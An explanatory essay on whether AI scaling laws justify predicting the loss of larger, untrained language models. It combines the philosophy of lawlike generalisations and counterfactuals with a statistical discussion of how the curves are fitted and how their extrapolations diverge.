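# The Warrant for Extrapolating AI Scaling Laws to Systems Not Yet Built

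## Scaling laws and what is inferred from them

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation that relates a trained model's error to the size of the model and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. Researchers obtain the equation by training a series of models at different scales and fitting a curve to the results. They then use the curve to estimate how a larger model would perform, often one that nobody has trained. AI developers use these estimates to plan very expensive training runs, and some forecasts of AI progress start from the same curves. Estimating the performance of a model that does not yet exist from the results of existing models is an inductive inference, so what justifies it is a question for the philosophy of science as well as for statistics.

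### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. They start at roughly random values. At each training step, the program processes a new batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. A typical run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) took 250,000 such steps, with about half a million tokens in each.

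The loss is the model's average error in predicting text outside its training data. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven. No predictor could reach zero on ordinary text, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way.

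Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. The first two roughly determine the third. To compute a prediction, the network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, so four more. Hence

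C ≈ 6ND

This holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, the calculation has to use the number of active parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the shortcut with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10%. Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

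### The standard formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed the form that most later work takes as its reference point:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already interpreted the irreducible loss this way, on stated assumptions about what happens with unlimited data and compute. In practice, researchers estimate E along with the other constants when they fit the curve. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D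 grow. Together the penalties make up the excess loss, the part that more resources can remove.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, has a smaller size penalty (0.05) but a larger data penalty (0.25), for a predicted loss of 1.99. The second decimal deserves little weight, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the published estimates and their error bars.

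Often only the total budget is of interest. For any given C there is a best way to divide it between parameters and tokens, subject to 6ND = C. At that best division N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Put these back into the formula and both penalties shrink at the same rate, so that they merge into one term:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

A and α have different values here, specific to compute. With the values above, the compute exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. The same form can describe loss as a function of N alone or D alone. If D stays fixed while N grows, for example, the constant E also includes the data penalty, because a bigger model cannot remove it.

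### What an exponent implies

To halve the excess loss, the resource must grow by a factor k such that k^(−α) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/α). Zhao and Ren (2026) derive the same multiplier in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* and note that it grows quickly as α gets small.

| Exponent α | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | about 10 times |
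| 0.154 | 70% | about 90 times |
| 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 89% | about a million times |

The last row needs care because exponents near 0.05 usually come from a different equation. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 for compute, but they fitted a pure power law without the floor E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly all fits of that kind give about 0.05. In such a fit, the millionfold increase halves the entire loss, including the floor. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to level off, since language has non-zero entropy. Adding a floor to the fit changes the exponent for the remaining loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from the openly released Pythia family both ways, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of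 two. An exponent quoted without its floor is therefore of little use for predicting how much the next tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss.

### Where the laws came from

Power-law learning curves are older than large language models. Theoretical work in the late 1980s and 1990s derived them for simplified cases, usually with error falling as the number of examples to the power −0.5 or −1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the curves on real problems. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of each dataset, each roughly twice the size of the last. They found power laws in all four fields, but error fell much more slowly than theory predicted, with exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. Better architectures lowered the curve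 without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also sketched a plateau at each end of the curve, with the power law holding only in between.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They varied model size, data and compute over a much wider range, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, and they advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a model four times as large. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

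### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation estimates a value between measured points, and extrapolation estimates one beyond them. An equation can be reliable for interpolation but not for extrapolation. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how many training tokens a model of a given size should have. For a model of 400 million parameters, well inside the range of their experiments, the estimates are 8.0, 7.7 and 9.2 billion tokens. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, they are 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion tokens. One of the methods used training runs of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and by that method's estimate the 10-trillion-parameter model would need nearly six million times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge "significant uncertainty" in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

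A small error in a scaling law's exponent causes a larger error in the prediction the further the curve is extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.01 and the curve is right at the largest measured run, the projected excess loss is off by about 7% at a thousand times that scale and by about 15% at a million times. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found that the parameter values that fit the measured points most closely do not generally extrapolate best, and recommends judging a law by its error on larger scales than those used in the fit.

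Testing whether a scaling law extrapolates takes held-out runs, which researchers leave out of the fit and use afterwards to check it. *Skaling* (2026) reports separate errors for interpolation, for larger models, for larger datasets, and for a "far" set that lies well beyond the fitted runs in both model and dataset size, with models of up to 25 billion parameters. *Predict before you train* (2026), which concerns models of particle-physics data rather than language, fitted a law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The law predicted the losses of five later models to within one percent, and the largest of these was trained with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

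People extrapolate despite the risk because the alternative is to train the large model and see how it performs. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once, so developers have to choose the right model size and training length beforehand. OpenAI similarly says in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that extensive model-specific tuning is not feasible for a run that large. The company fitted a one-resource law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted the final loss shortly after the run had started, without using any partial results. Even the small runs can require a lot of compute in total. Hestness and colleagues, who had already proposed using the curves to project the compute needed for a given accuracy, put their own experiments at roughly 50 years of GPU time. Nguyen (2026) argues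 in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that scaling laws are one of the few far-reaching predictive tools in deep learning because they make it possible to estimate a final loss before committing the resources, though he adds that their exact form is still under revision.

### The chain of inference

People reason from small training runs to statements about future AI through five kinds of claim. The first is a measurement of the loss reached by a model with a given number of parameters and amount of data. The second is a curve fitted to such measurements, which is a general claim about how loss varies with scale. The third is a projection from the curve, a conditional claim about the loss that a system of a stated size and recipe would have if somebody built it. (The recipe is everything about training other than scale, such as the architecture, the kind of data and the tuning.)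 The fourth is an inference from the projected loss to the system's abilities, for instance that it could write working software. The fifth is an unconditional forecast that a system with those abilities will exist by a certain date.

Warrant is what entitles someone to believe a claim to a given degree. In the chain of inference from training runs to a larger model's abilities, evidence for one step may not warrant the next. Inferring a curve from the runs requires sound measurements and some reason to prefer that curve to others that fit about as well. Projecting a larger model's loss from the curve requires reason to think that the relation continues past the largest run and that the training recipe will not change in ways that matter. Even an accurate projection of loss would not establish the model's abilities. In the paper that made scaling laws famous, Kaplan and colleagues called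 for further work on whether lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

When a model reaches a given score also depends on other factors, such as money, chips and companies' decisions. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, would be 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. Forecasters could not have derived that date from a curve relating loss to compute, because the date depended partly on when DeepMind chose to train such a model.

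Because the argument depends on all four steps, doubts about them accumulate. If each step has a 90% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 66% chance of being sound. At 70% per step, the figure is 24%. These numbers are only an illustration, and an unsound step does not make the conclusion false. A system with the forecast abilities might still arrive on time, perhaps through a change in the training recipe that the curve did not account for, but the scaling law would not have been a reason to expect it.

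## What a projection claims: summary, law, counterfactual or forecast

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94. For a run with 100 times the compute, with ten times as many parameters (700 billion) and ten times as many training tokens (14 trillion), they give about 1.81. The claim that "a model with 100 times the compute has a loss of 1.81" could mean four different things. It could be a summary of past runs, reporting where the curve through them leads. It could be a generalisation about all runs of that kind, including runs nobody has made. It could be a conditional about this one model, giving the loss it would have if someone trained it, or a forecast that the model will exist.

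| Reading | What would make it true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of past runs | The runs had the reported losses, and the fitted curve passes through 1.81 at the larger scale | A mistake in the measurements or the fit |
| Lawlike generalisation | Every run with that recipe, at any scale in a stated range, has a loss close to the curve, and any further run would too | A single run in the range that followed the recipe and missed the curve |
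| Conditional about one run | The model would have a loss of about 1.81 if someone trained it with that recipe | That same run, if someone makes it and gets a different loss |
| Forecast | Someone trains such a model by a stated date, and its loss is about 1.81 | The date passes without such a model, or its loss is different |

The summary concerns only runs already made, so no result from the larger run can refute it. The generalisation implies the conditional if its range includes the larger scale, but the conditional does not imply the generalisation, because a curve could be right at 100 times the compute and wrong at 1,000 times. The forecast can fail even if the conditional is true, for instance if nobody pays for the run. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) say that the claim that error falls as a power law of compute is falsifiable. According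 to the table, this is true of every reading except the summary.

A developer deciding whether to pay for the run needs the conditional but has only the data behind the summary. Whether those data support the conditional depends on what kind of regularity they show.

### Lawlike and accidental generalisations

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this difference in the 1940s with the coins in his pocket. Even if all of them were silver on VE Day, 8 May 1945, it does not follow that a certain penny would have been silver if it had been in his pocket that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives Roderick Chisholm's example that all gold is malleable. From that, it does follow that a given piece of metal would be malleable if it were gold. Philosophers call the statement about gold lawlike and the one about the coins accidental, though both may be true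 without exception.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* discusses a pair of examples from Bas van Fraassen that show how little the wording helps in telling the two apart. No gold sphere is a mile in diameter, and no uranium sphere is either. Both statements are presumably true of the whole universe. But a uranium sphere of that size could never exist, because it would exceed the critical mass above which a chain reaction starts. Nothing comparable rules out the gold sphere, which just happens not to exist.

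A generalisation can be lawlike rather than accidental even if it holds only in one place or for one kind of system. Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared holds only on Earth. A scaling law that holds only for one architecture and one kind of text could be lawlike in the same way.

Suppose every model in a study has fewer than 2 billion parameters and a loss close to a single curve. The limit on size resembles the fact about gold spheres, since it probably reflects the researchers' budget. Such limits are common. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found only 13 with models above 2 billion parameters. A projection works only if the fit to the curve is more like the fact about uranium. The same runs are instances of both generalisations, so counting them cannot show which would still hold if the study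 included a larger model.

The name "scaling law" can make a projection look more settled than it is. Philosophers often say that laws "support" counterfactuals, and Maudlin, in *A Modest Proposal*, separates two senses of the phrase. One is about belief. People who accept that a generalisation is a law will generally also accept that a further case would have conformed to it. So someone who calls a fitted curve a law has, in effect, already accepted the projection.

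### Could the regularity be an accident of publication?

Goodman also held that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. In one, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, there are a hundred men in a room, and the first fifty you ask are all third sons. You could reasonably raise your expectation that the next man is one too, although nobody thinks a law explains the pattern. Perhaps someone invited only third sons. Other critics point out that, with suitable background beliefs, almost any generalisation can gain support from its instances.

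Jackson and Pargetter propose a different condition. If the observed cases all have a feature that the unobserved cases lack, they support a conclusion about the unobserved cases only if they would have shown the same regularity without that feature. The critics dispute this condition too, but it is useful to apply it to scaling. The observed models are small, so they support a conclusion about large models only if they would still have been on the curve had they been large. That assumption is almost the projection itself, so the condition gives no independent reason to believe the projection, though it does identify the assumption that needs other evidence.

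Choosing which runs to publish could create a regularity, much as choosing guests could fill a room with third sons. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty models, finds fourteen close to a line, attributes the other six to bad tuning and leaves them out of the paper. "All the published runs lie close to the line" is then true in the same way as the statement about Goodman's coins. If the paper had included one of the six, that run would not have been close to the line.

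Researchers can sometimes legitimately leave runs out of a fit. A scaling law usually concerns well-tuned models, so a run that failed because of a faulty setting is not a counterexample. It matters whether the researchers could have identified the fault without looking at the final loss, which outsiders can rarely check. Li and colleagues found that 45 of the 51 papers gave a quantified scaling law, but only 17 provided their scores or saved models, and 23 did not describe how they had fitted the curve. Some researchers had dropped outliers from their smallest models or datasets. Most papers that stated how many data points went into a fit used fewer than 50, and at least one used only four. This is evidence of poor reporting, but it does not show that anyone hid contrary results.

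Selection after the fact also cannot explain success on a run that the researchers had not seen when they fitted the curve, so the accurate predictions in *Predict before you train* are hard to dismiss as an accident. Laboratories could still be selective by publishing only their successful predictions. The best protection would be a public record of predictions made before the runs start.

### What would happen if someone built it

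Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals, statements of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A possible world, in their account, is a complete way that things could have been. The counterfactual is true if, of the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in all those most similar to ours. Hill explains in *Possible World Semantics* that similarity is partly a matter of sharing our past and partly a matter of having similar laws of nature.

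These philosophers' procedure also applies to machine learning. We start with all the situations in which someone trains a 700-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens. We discard those that differ from the actual world more than they need to, such as ones in which people write a different kind of English. Then we check whether the loss is 1.81 in every situation that remains.

Training starts from random parameter values, so situations that differ only in those values could be equally close to ours and end with slightly different losses. Lewis allows such ties (Stalnaker assumes a single closest situation) and requires a counterfactual to hold in every closest situation. On his account, the claim that the loss would be exactly 1.81 is then false, so it is safer to project a range. Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a probabilistic variant of Lewis's account in which some counterfactuals are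 slightly easier to make true, which seems to suit a projection with an error band.

A harder problem is deciding what to hold fixed in a counterfactual. W. V. Quine asked what Caesar would have done if he had been in command in the Korean War. The right answer is that he would have used the atom bomb in conversations where we let him learn about modern weapons, and catapults in conversations where we keep him as he was. Lewis concluded that the truth of a counterfactual depends partly on the context in which someone asserts it.

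Projections also depend on where the extra compute goes. If it all goes into parameters, so that a 7-trillion-parameter model trains on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.87, only a little over half the improvement it gives when parameters and data grow together. Even "the same recipe" is ambiguous, because the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) changes with scale. The larger run could keep the old learning rate or the old method of choosing one. Such details matter in practice. Li and colleagues describe a replication study in which Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann to learning-rate schedules, other training settings and the way of counting parameters, and could reproduce either result by adjusting these. So there is no single answer to what loss 100 times the compute would give until someone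 states the recipe.

For the old curve to apply to a larger model, the condition has to be "if someone trained it with this recipe", and the recipe has to be on record. If the condition leaves the recipe out, the closest situation in which someone builds the model may involve a different recipe. Goodman raised a similar problem about striking a match. A dry match would normally light if someone struck it. But if a person is determined to prevent a fire and will strike the match only if it is wet, it is false that the match would have lit if that person had struck it. Many developers are in a similar position, because they would not spend 100 times as much on a run without first improving the recipe. In the closest situation where they build the larger model, they have changed the architecture or the data.

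If the recipe requires that training go well, and the only sign that it did is a loss near the curve, no run could refute the projection, because any run that missed the curve would count as a departure from the recipe. Philosophers discuss the same problem with ceteris paribus laws, which hold "other things being equal".

Lewis's account explains what a projection means, but not how anyone could know that one is true. According to Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Lewis relied on the everyday notion of overall similarity that people apply to faces and towns. Earlier theories of Goodman's type instead used laws to derive the consequent from the antecedent and some true background facts. The everyday notion is of little help with a training run, because to know the loss in the closest situation, we need to know how training behaves at that scale.

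### One conditional before and after the run

Suppose that in January a laboratory writes down a recipe and claims that if it trained a 700-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens with this recipe, the model's loss would be between 1.79 and 1.83. Nobody yet knows whether the run will go ahead, and "would" does not imply that it won't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people sometimes use such conditionals to argue that the first part is true. For example, if there had been intensive farming in the Americas before Columbus, it would have changed the landscape in certain ways, and researchers find those changes.

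If the laboratory finishes the run in June, the result settles whether the January claim is true. No other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself, a principle philosophers call strong centering. So once the condition is met, the conditional is true if the measured loss is in the range and false if it isn't. A loss of 1.82 would make the claim true, and a loss of 1.95 would make it false. However, the run has to be the one the laboratory described. If the engineers changed the learning rate in April because training had become unstable, either side could argue that the condition was never met. Another company's model of the same size, trained on different text, would not settle the claim.

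If the laboratory cancels the run in February and nobody else ever does it, the claim permanently becomes a counterfactual. The evidence for it is the same as it was in January. Other runs, such as one with 50 times the compute, could still provide further evidence, but a direct test is no longer possible.

Todd (1964), in *Counterfactual Conditionals and the Presuppositions of Induction*, argues that induction to counterfactual cases requires assumptions that other induction does not. For a cancelled training run, one plausible assumption of this kind is that the reason for the cancellation was unrelated to the loss the run would have reached. If laboratories tend to cancel runs when pilot models do badly, the runs that go ahead will do better on average than the cancelled ones would have. A curve that has predicted completed runs well may then be too optimistic about the cancelled ones.

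### Projections and predictions

Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions or greenhouse gas concentrations. The scenario rests on assumptions about economies and technology that may turn out to be wrong. A prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually develop. A warming projection does not fail just because emissions depart from its scenario, so a fair test of an old projection has to allow for what people actually emitted.

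For a scaling law, the scenario consists of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training recipe. Training a smaller model than expected does not refute the projection for the larger one, and an old projection should be judged at the scale the developer actually chose. The projection becomes a forecast only when someone adds a claim about how likely the scenario is.

Scaling laws differ from climate models in that a new training recipe can change the law's constants, and then the old curve no longer applies at any scale. In a climate model, a new emissions scenario changes only the model's input, because the physics stays the same whatever people emit.

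### How much a scaling law would survive

Lange (2009), in *Must the Fundamental Laws of Physics be Complete?*, uses counterfactuals to say what a law of nature is. He considers sets of truths that include everything that follows logically from their members. He calls such a set stable if all its members would still have been true under every supposition consistent with the set. (The full definition also covers nested suppositions, of the form "if p had been so, then if q had been so".) He proposes that the laws are the members of a stable set that does not contain every truth. Because the suppositions are defined by consistency with the set, this avoids the circularity of defining laws as the truths that would still hold under any supposition consistent with the laws.

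The truth that all gold cubes are smaller than a cubic mile fails this test. Nothing in the set rules out Bill Gates wanting a larger cube, and Lange suggests that if he had wanted one, there would have been one.

Another of Lange's examples closely resembles a scaling law. On a dry, flat road, pressing a certain car's accelerator pedal by x inches produces an acceleration of f(x). This would still have been true if the driver had pressed a little farther on some occasion, but it might have been false if the engine had had six cylinders instead of four. You could add a description of the engine to the set, so that a six-cylinder engine is no longer consistent with it. But the engine might have been different if the factory had been different, so a description of the factory has to be added too. Lange sees little prospect of reaching a stable set before it contains every truth.

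Lange does not discuss machine learning, and his main thesis concerns only fundamental physics. If we apply his test anyway, a scaling law does not count as a law of nature, for the same reason that the pedal function does not. The curve would have been different with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Adding the recipe to the set does not help, because the recipe would have been different if the researchers had chosen otherwise, and the same problem recurs with whatever we add next.

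A projection requires only that the curve would still hold if the scale changed and the recipe stayed the same. The pedal function is useful to a driver even though it depends on the engine. But Lange says only that the function would still hold if the pedal were pressed "a little farther", and a real pedal eventually reaches the floor. How far a scaling law holds is a factual question about that law. Li and colleagues report that researchers have no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the fitted runs a scaling law can remain accurate.

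### Trend lines and laws

Some critics think the word "law" is a mistake. Gary Marcus, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, calls scaling laws "empirical generalizations, not physical laws". He adds that recent large models, not yet public when he was writing, were less powerful than the supposed laws had predicted. This second point is about what the models could do, so it would count against a scaling law for loss only if the measured losses had also deviated from the predicted curve.

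His first point is correct, but many physical laws began in the same way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that scientists found the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm as regularities in data and explained them only later. So a purely empirical relation can still support claims about new cases. However, the list includes only successes. The Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century numerical rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, fitted the known planets well, and it also fitted Uranus, discovered in 1781. But Neptune, discovered later, was much closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

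A better reason to separate scaling laws from ordinary trend lines is that researchers can experiment on scale. They set the number of parameters and the amount of data and then measure the loss, whereas nobody can set the year in a chart of prices over time. These experiments are good evidence of what would have happened with the same recipe at another scale within the tested range. They are much weaker evidence about a model 100 times larger than any yet tried. An established theory of why loss follows a power law might support predictions beyond the tested range. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the reason is still unknown, and that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

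## Fitting a curve and choosing among its rivals

Without a theory that predicts the exponents, researchers have to estimate them from the runs they can afford. Each step involves a choice, and different choices can produce curves that fit the same runs about equally well but predict different losses for a larger model.

### From training runs to a projection

Researchers start by choosing a set of runs, often called a scaling ladder. The usual design is a grid of many model sizes and many amounts of data, and most of its compute goes to the corner with the largest models and the most data. In *Skaling*, a group at Meta tested an L-shaped design that keeps only the two edges of the grid that need the least compute. The smallest models train on every amount of data, and models of every size train on the smallest amounts. On the group's own 134 runs, this design cut the compute of the fitted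 runs to about a fifth but raised the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 14.6%.

The next choice is the functional form, a formula with some constants left to be fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has five such constants. A computer then searches for the values that minimise the fitting error, a measure of the gaps between predicted and measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the losses, so that a 1% gap counts equally at any loss. They also used a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of a small gap but only in proportion to a large one, so that a single bad run has less influence. They treated gaps above about 0.1% of the loss as large. Most gaps are bigger than that, so their method comes close to minimising the average absolute gap.

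Because no equation gives the best constants directly, a computer starts from a guess and changes the constants in small steps until no small change improves the fit. Different guesses can lead to different answers, so Hoffmann and colleagues started from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best fit.

Researchers then test the fitted curve on held-out runs, preferably ones larger than any in the fit, before they use it for a projection.

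### How the error grows with distance

In the simplest case, only compute varies and the irreducible loss E is already known. Subtracting E from each measured loss and taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

Ordinary linear regression then gives the standard error of the predicted log excess loss, which is the typical size of the error in the fitted line at a given point:

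s·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here x is the logarithm of compute, x* is its value for the planned run, and x̄ is its average over the n runs in the fit. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of those runs from x̄, and s is the typical scatter of the runs around the line.

The fitted line can be wrong in its height and in its slope. An error in height shifts the whole line up or down, and it shrinks with more runs, which is why the formula contains 1/n. An error in slope, which is the exponent, tilts the line around the centre of the data, so its effect grows with distance from that centre. Far from the data, the slope error dominates, and doubling the distance nearly doubles the total error. A wider range of runs increases Sxx, which makes the slope estimate more precise.

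Suppose a laboratory makes seven runs from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, each with about three times the compute of the one before, and they scatter by 1% of the excess loss. The standard error is then 0.4% at the centre of the range, 0.7% at the largest run and 2.1% at 10^25 FLOP. (An actual run at that scale would also have its own scatter of 1%.)

An error of 2.1% is small for an extrapolation by a factor of 10,000, but it depends on the strong assumptions that the runs scatter independently and by similar amounts, the line stays straight, and the floor is known exactly. In practice the floor must also be fitted, and small-model experiments give unstable estimates of it.

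### Two curves with different floors

Consider two curves for the same ladder. This time x is compute itself, in units of 10^18 FLOP.

Curve 1: L = 1.7 + 2.0·x^(−0.10)

Curve 2: L = 1.4 + 2.3·x^(−0.0823)

| Compute (FLOP) | x | Loss on curve 1 | Loss on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10^19 | 10 | 3.29 | 3.30 |
| 10^20 | 100 | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| 10^21 | 1,000 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
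| 10^23 | 100,000 | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| 10^25 | 10,000,000 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.70 | 1.40 |

From x = 1 to x = 1,000 the curves differ by at most about 0.015, or half a percent of the loss. For comparison, the most accurate formula in *Skaling* has an average error of 0.3% to 0.4% on held-out runs inside the grid. With errors of that size, a researcher could not reliably distinguish the curves using a handful of runs, but might with a large number of accurate runs. Curve 2 has a lower floor, a smaller exponent and a larger coefficient, and these differences almost cancel within the measured range.

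The curves differ by 0.09 at 10^25 FLOP and by 0.3 in the limit. With the floor fixed at 1.7, the regression formula gave a standard error of 2.1% of the excess loss at 10^25 FLOP, which is less than 0.01. So in this example the uncertainty about the floor matters far more than the uncertainty the formula measures. Curve 2 reaches a loss of 2.01 at 10^25 FLOP, while on curve 1, reaching that loss takes about 12 times as much compute.

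### Near-equal fits in practice

The most influential scaling study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, went wrong at the fitting step. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the study's data from the vector graphics of its published figures and refitted the formula. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the published constants fitted the recovered data poorly, and the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated those intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on random resamples of the runs, and the optimiser had stopped too early during the repeats. *Skaling* reports that the replication nevertheless reaffirmed the study's practical rule of roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

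Better optimisation would have prevented those mistakes, but Mlodozeniec and Frei show that even near-perfect optimisation can leave the extrapolation unsettled. They made an artificial ladder of ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% random noise, and fitted a three-constant power law with a floor. Two fits had errors within 0.12% of each other, and the better one was within 0.02% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest run, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. They had designed the ladder to be ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

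They also studied four real ladders: Hoffmann and colleagues' data, Meta's runs for Llama 3, a set from Apple, and an open collection called Delphi. Each had between 81 and 149 runs. They fitted each ladder with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. From these, they picked the ones that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Between these two fits, the compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

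Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, so some of the rival curves were better fits. A more thorough search would remove those differences. The spread that would remain among near-optimal fits to the real ladders is still unknown, because the exact calculation for five constants required too much computation.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. They divide the possible values of the constants into boxes and rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss at each measured run. Two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest predictions for everything inside it. From these they calculate a lower limit on the fitting error of any curve in the box. If that limit is higher than the error of a fit they have already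 found, they discard the box. Otherwise, they split it and repeat. The same method can find the full range of predictions at a larger scale from all fits within, say, 1% of the best. For three constants, finding each end of the range took less than a minute.

Publishing such a range would be better than publishing a single curve, but the range is not a confidence interval. It depends on the chosen tolerance and does not account for how the losses would have varied with other random starting values. It also covers only one formula. In the artificial example, the data came from a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. Under that law, the loss at 300 times the largest run would be about 0.045, but every near-optimal fit gives a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, because the fitted formula can match the change in slope only by including a floor.

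### Changing the formula

Because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula simply adds its two penalties, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The Meta group behind *Skaling* checked this on Farseer, a set of 404 runs from a 2025 study, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated the slopes of the loss directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming a scaling law. Across most of the grid, extra data helped larger models more. They therefore proposed a formula with one more constant, k:

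L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula when k = 1. For any other value of k, the effect of extra data depends on model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' original equation.

To test the formula, they sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by the ratio of training tokens to parameters. They held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted several laws to the rest. One rival was the Farseer study's own law, which has nine constants and lets the effect of data vary with model size in a more complicated way. Another was a separate power law for each group.

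| Law | Number of constants | Average error, all 112 runs | Average error, 10 to 40 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 5 | 2.34% | 3.47% |
| Separate power law for each ratio | 3 per ratio | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.60% | 0.88% |

The additive law's pooled error is 3.9 times the new law's. Inside the grid, the additive law accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but that close fit was a poor guide to its accuracy on runs that used more compute. Farseer did slightly worse than Skaling despite having three more constants. The Meta group suggests that this may be partly because Farseer is harder to fit.

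The advantage varies across tests. On seven Farseer runs that were far outside the grid in both size and data, the average errors were nearly the same, at 2.31% for Skaling and 2.46% for the additive law. The two laws also performed about equally well on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data. The group had looked at slopes across the Farseer grid before settling on the formula, so the 112 runs may not be a fully independent test of that choice. The gains on the group's own grid make it less likely that the formula suits only one dataset. The error on the farthest runs there fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, although there were only three such runs.

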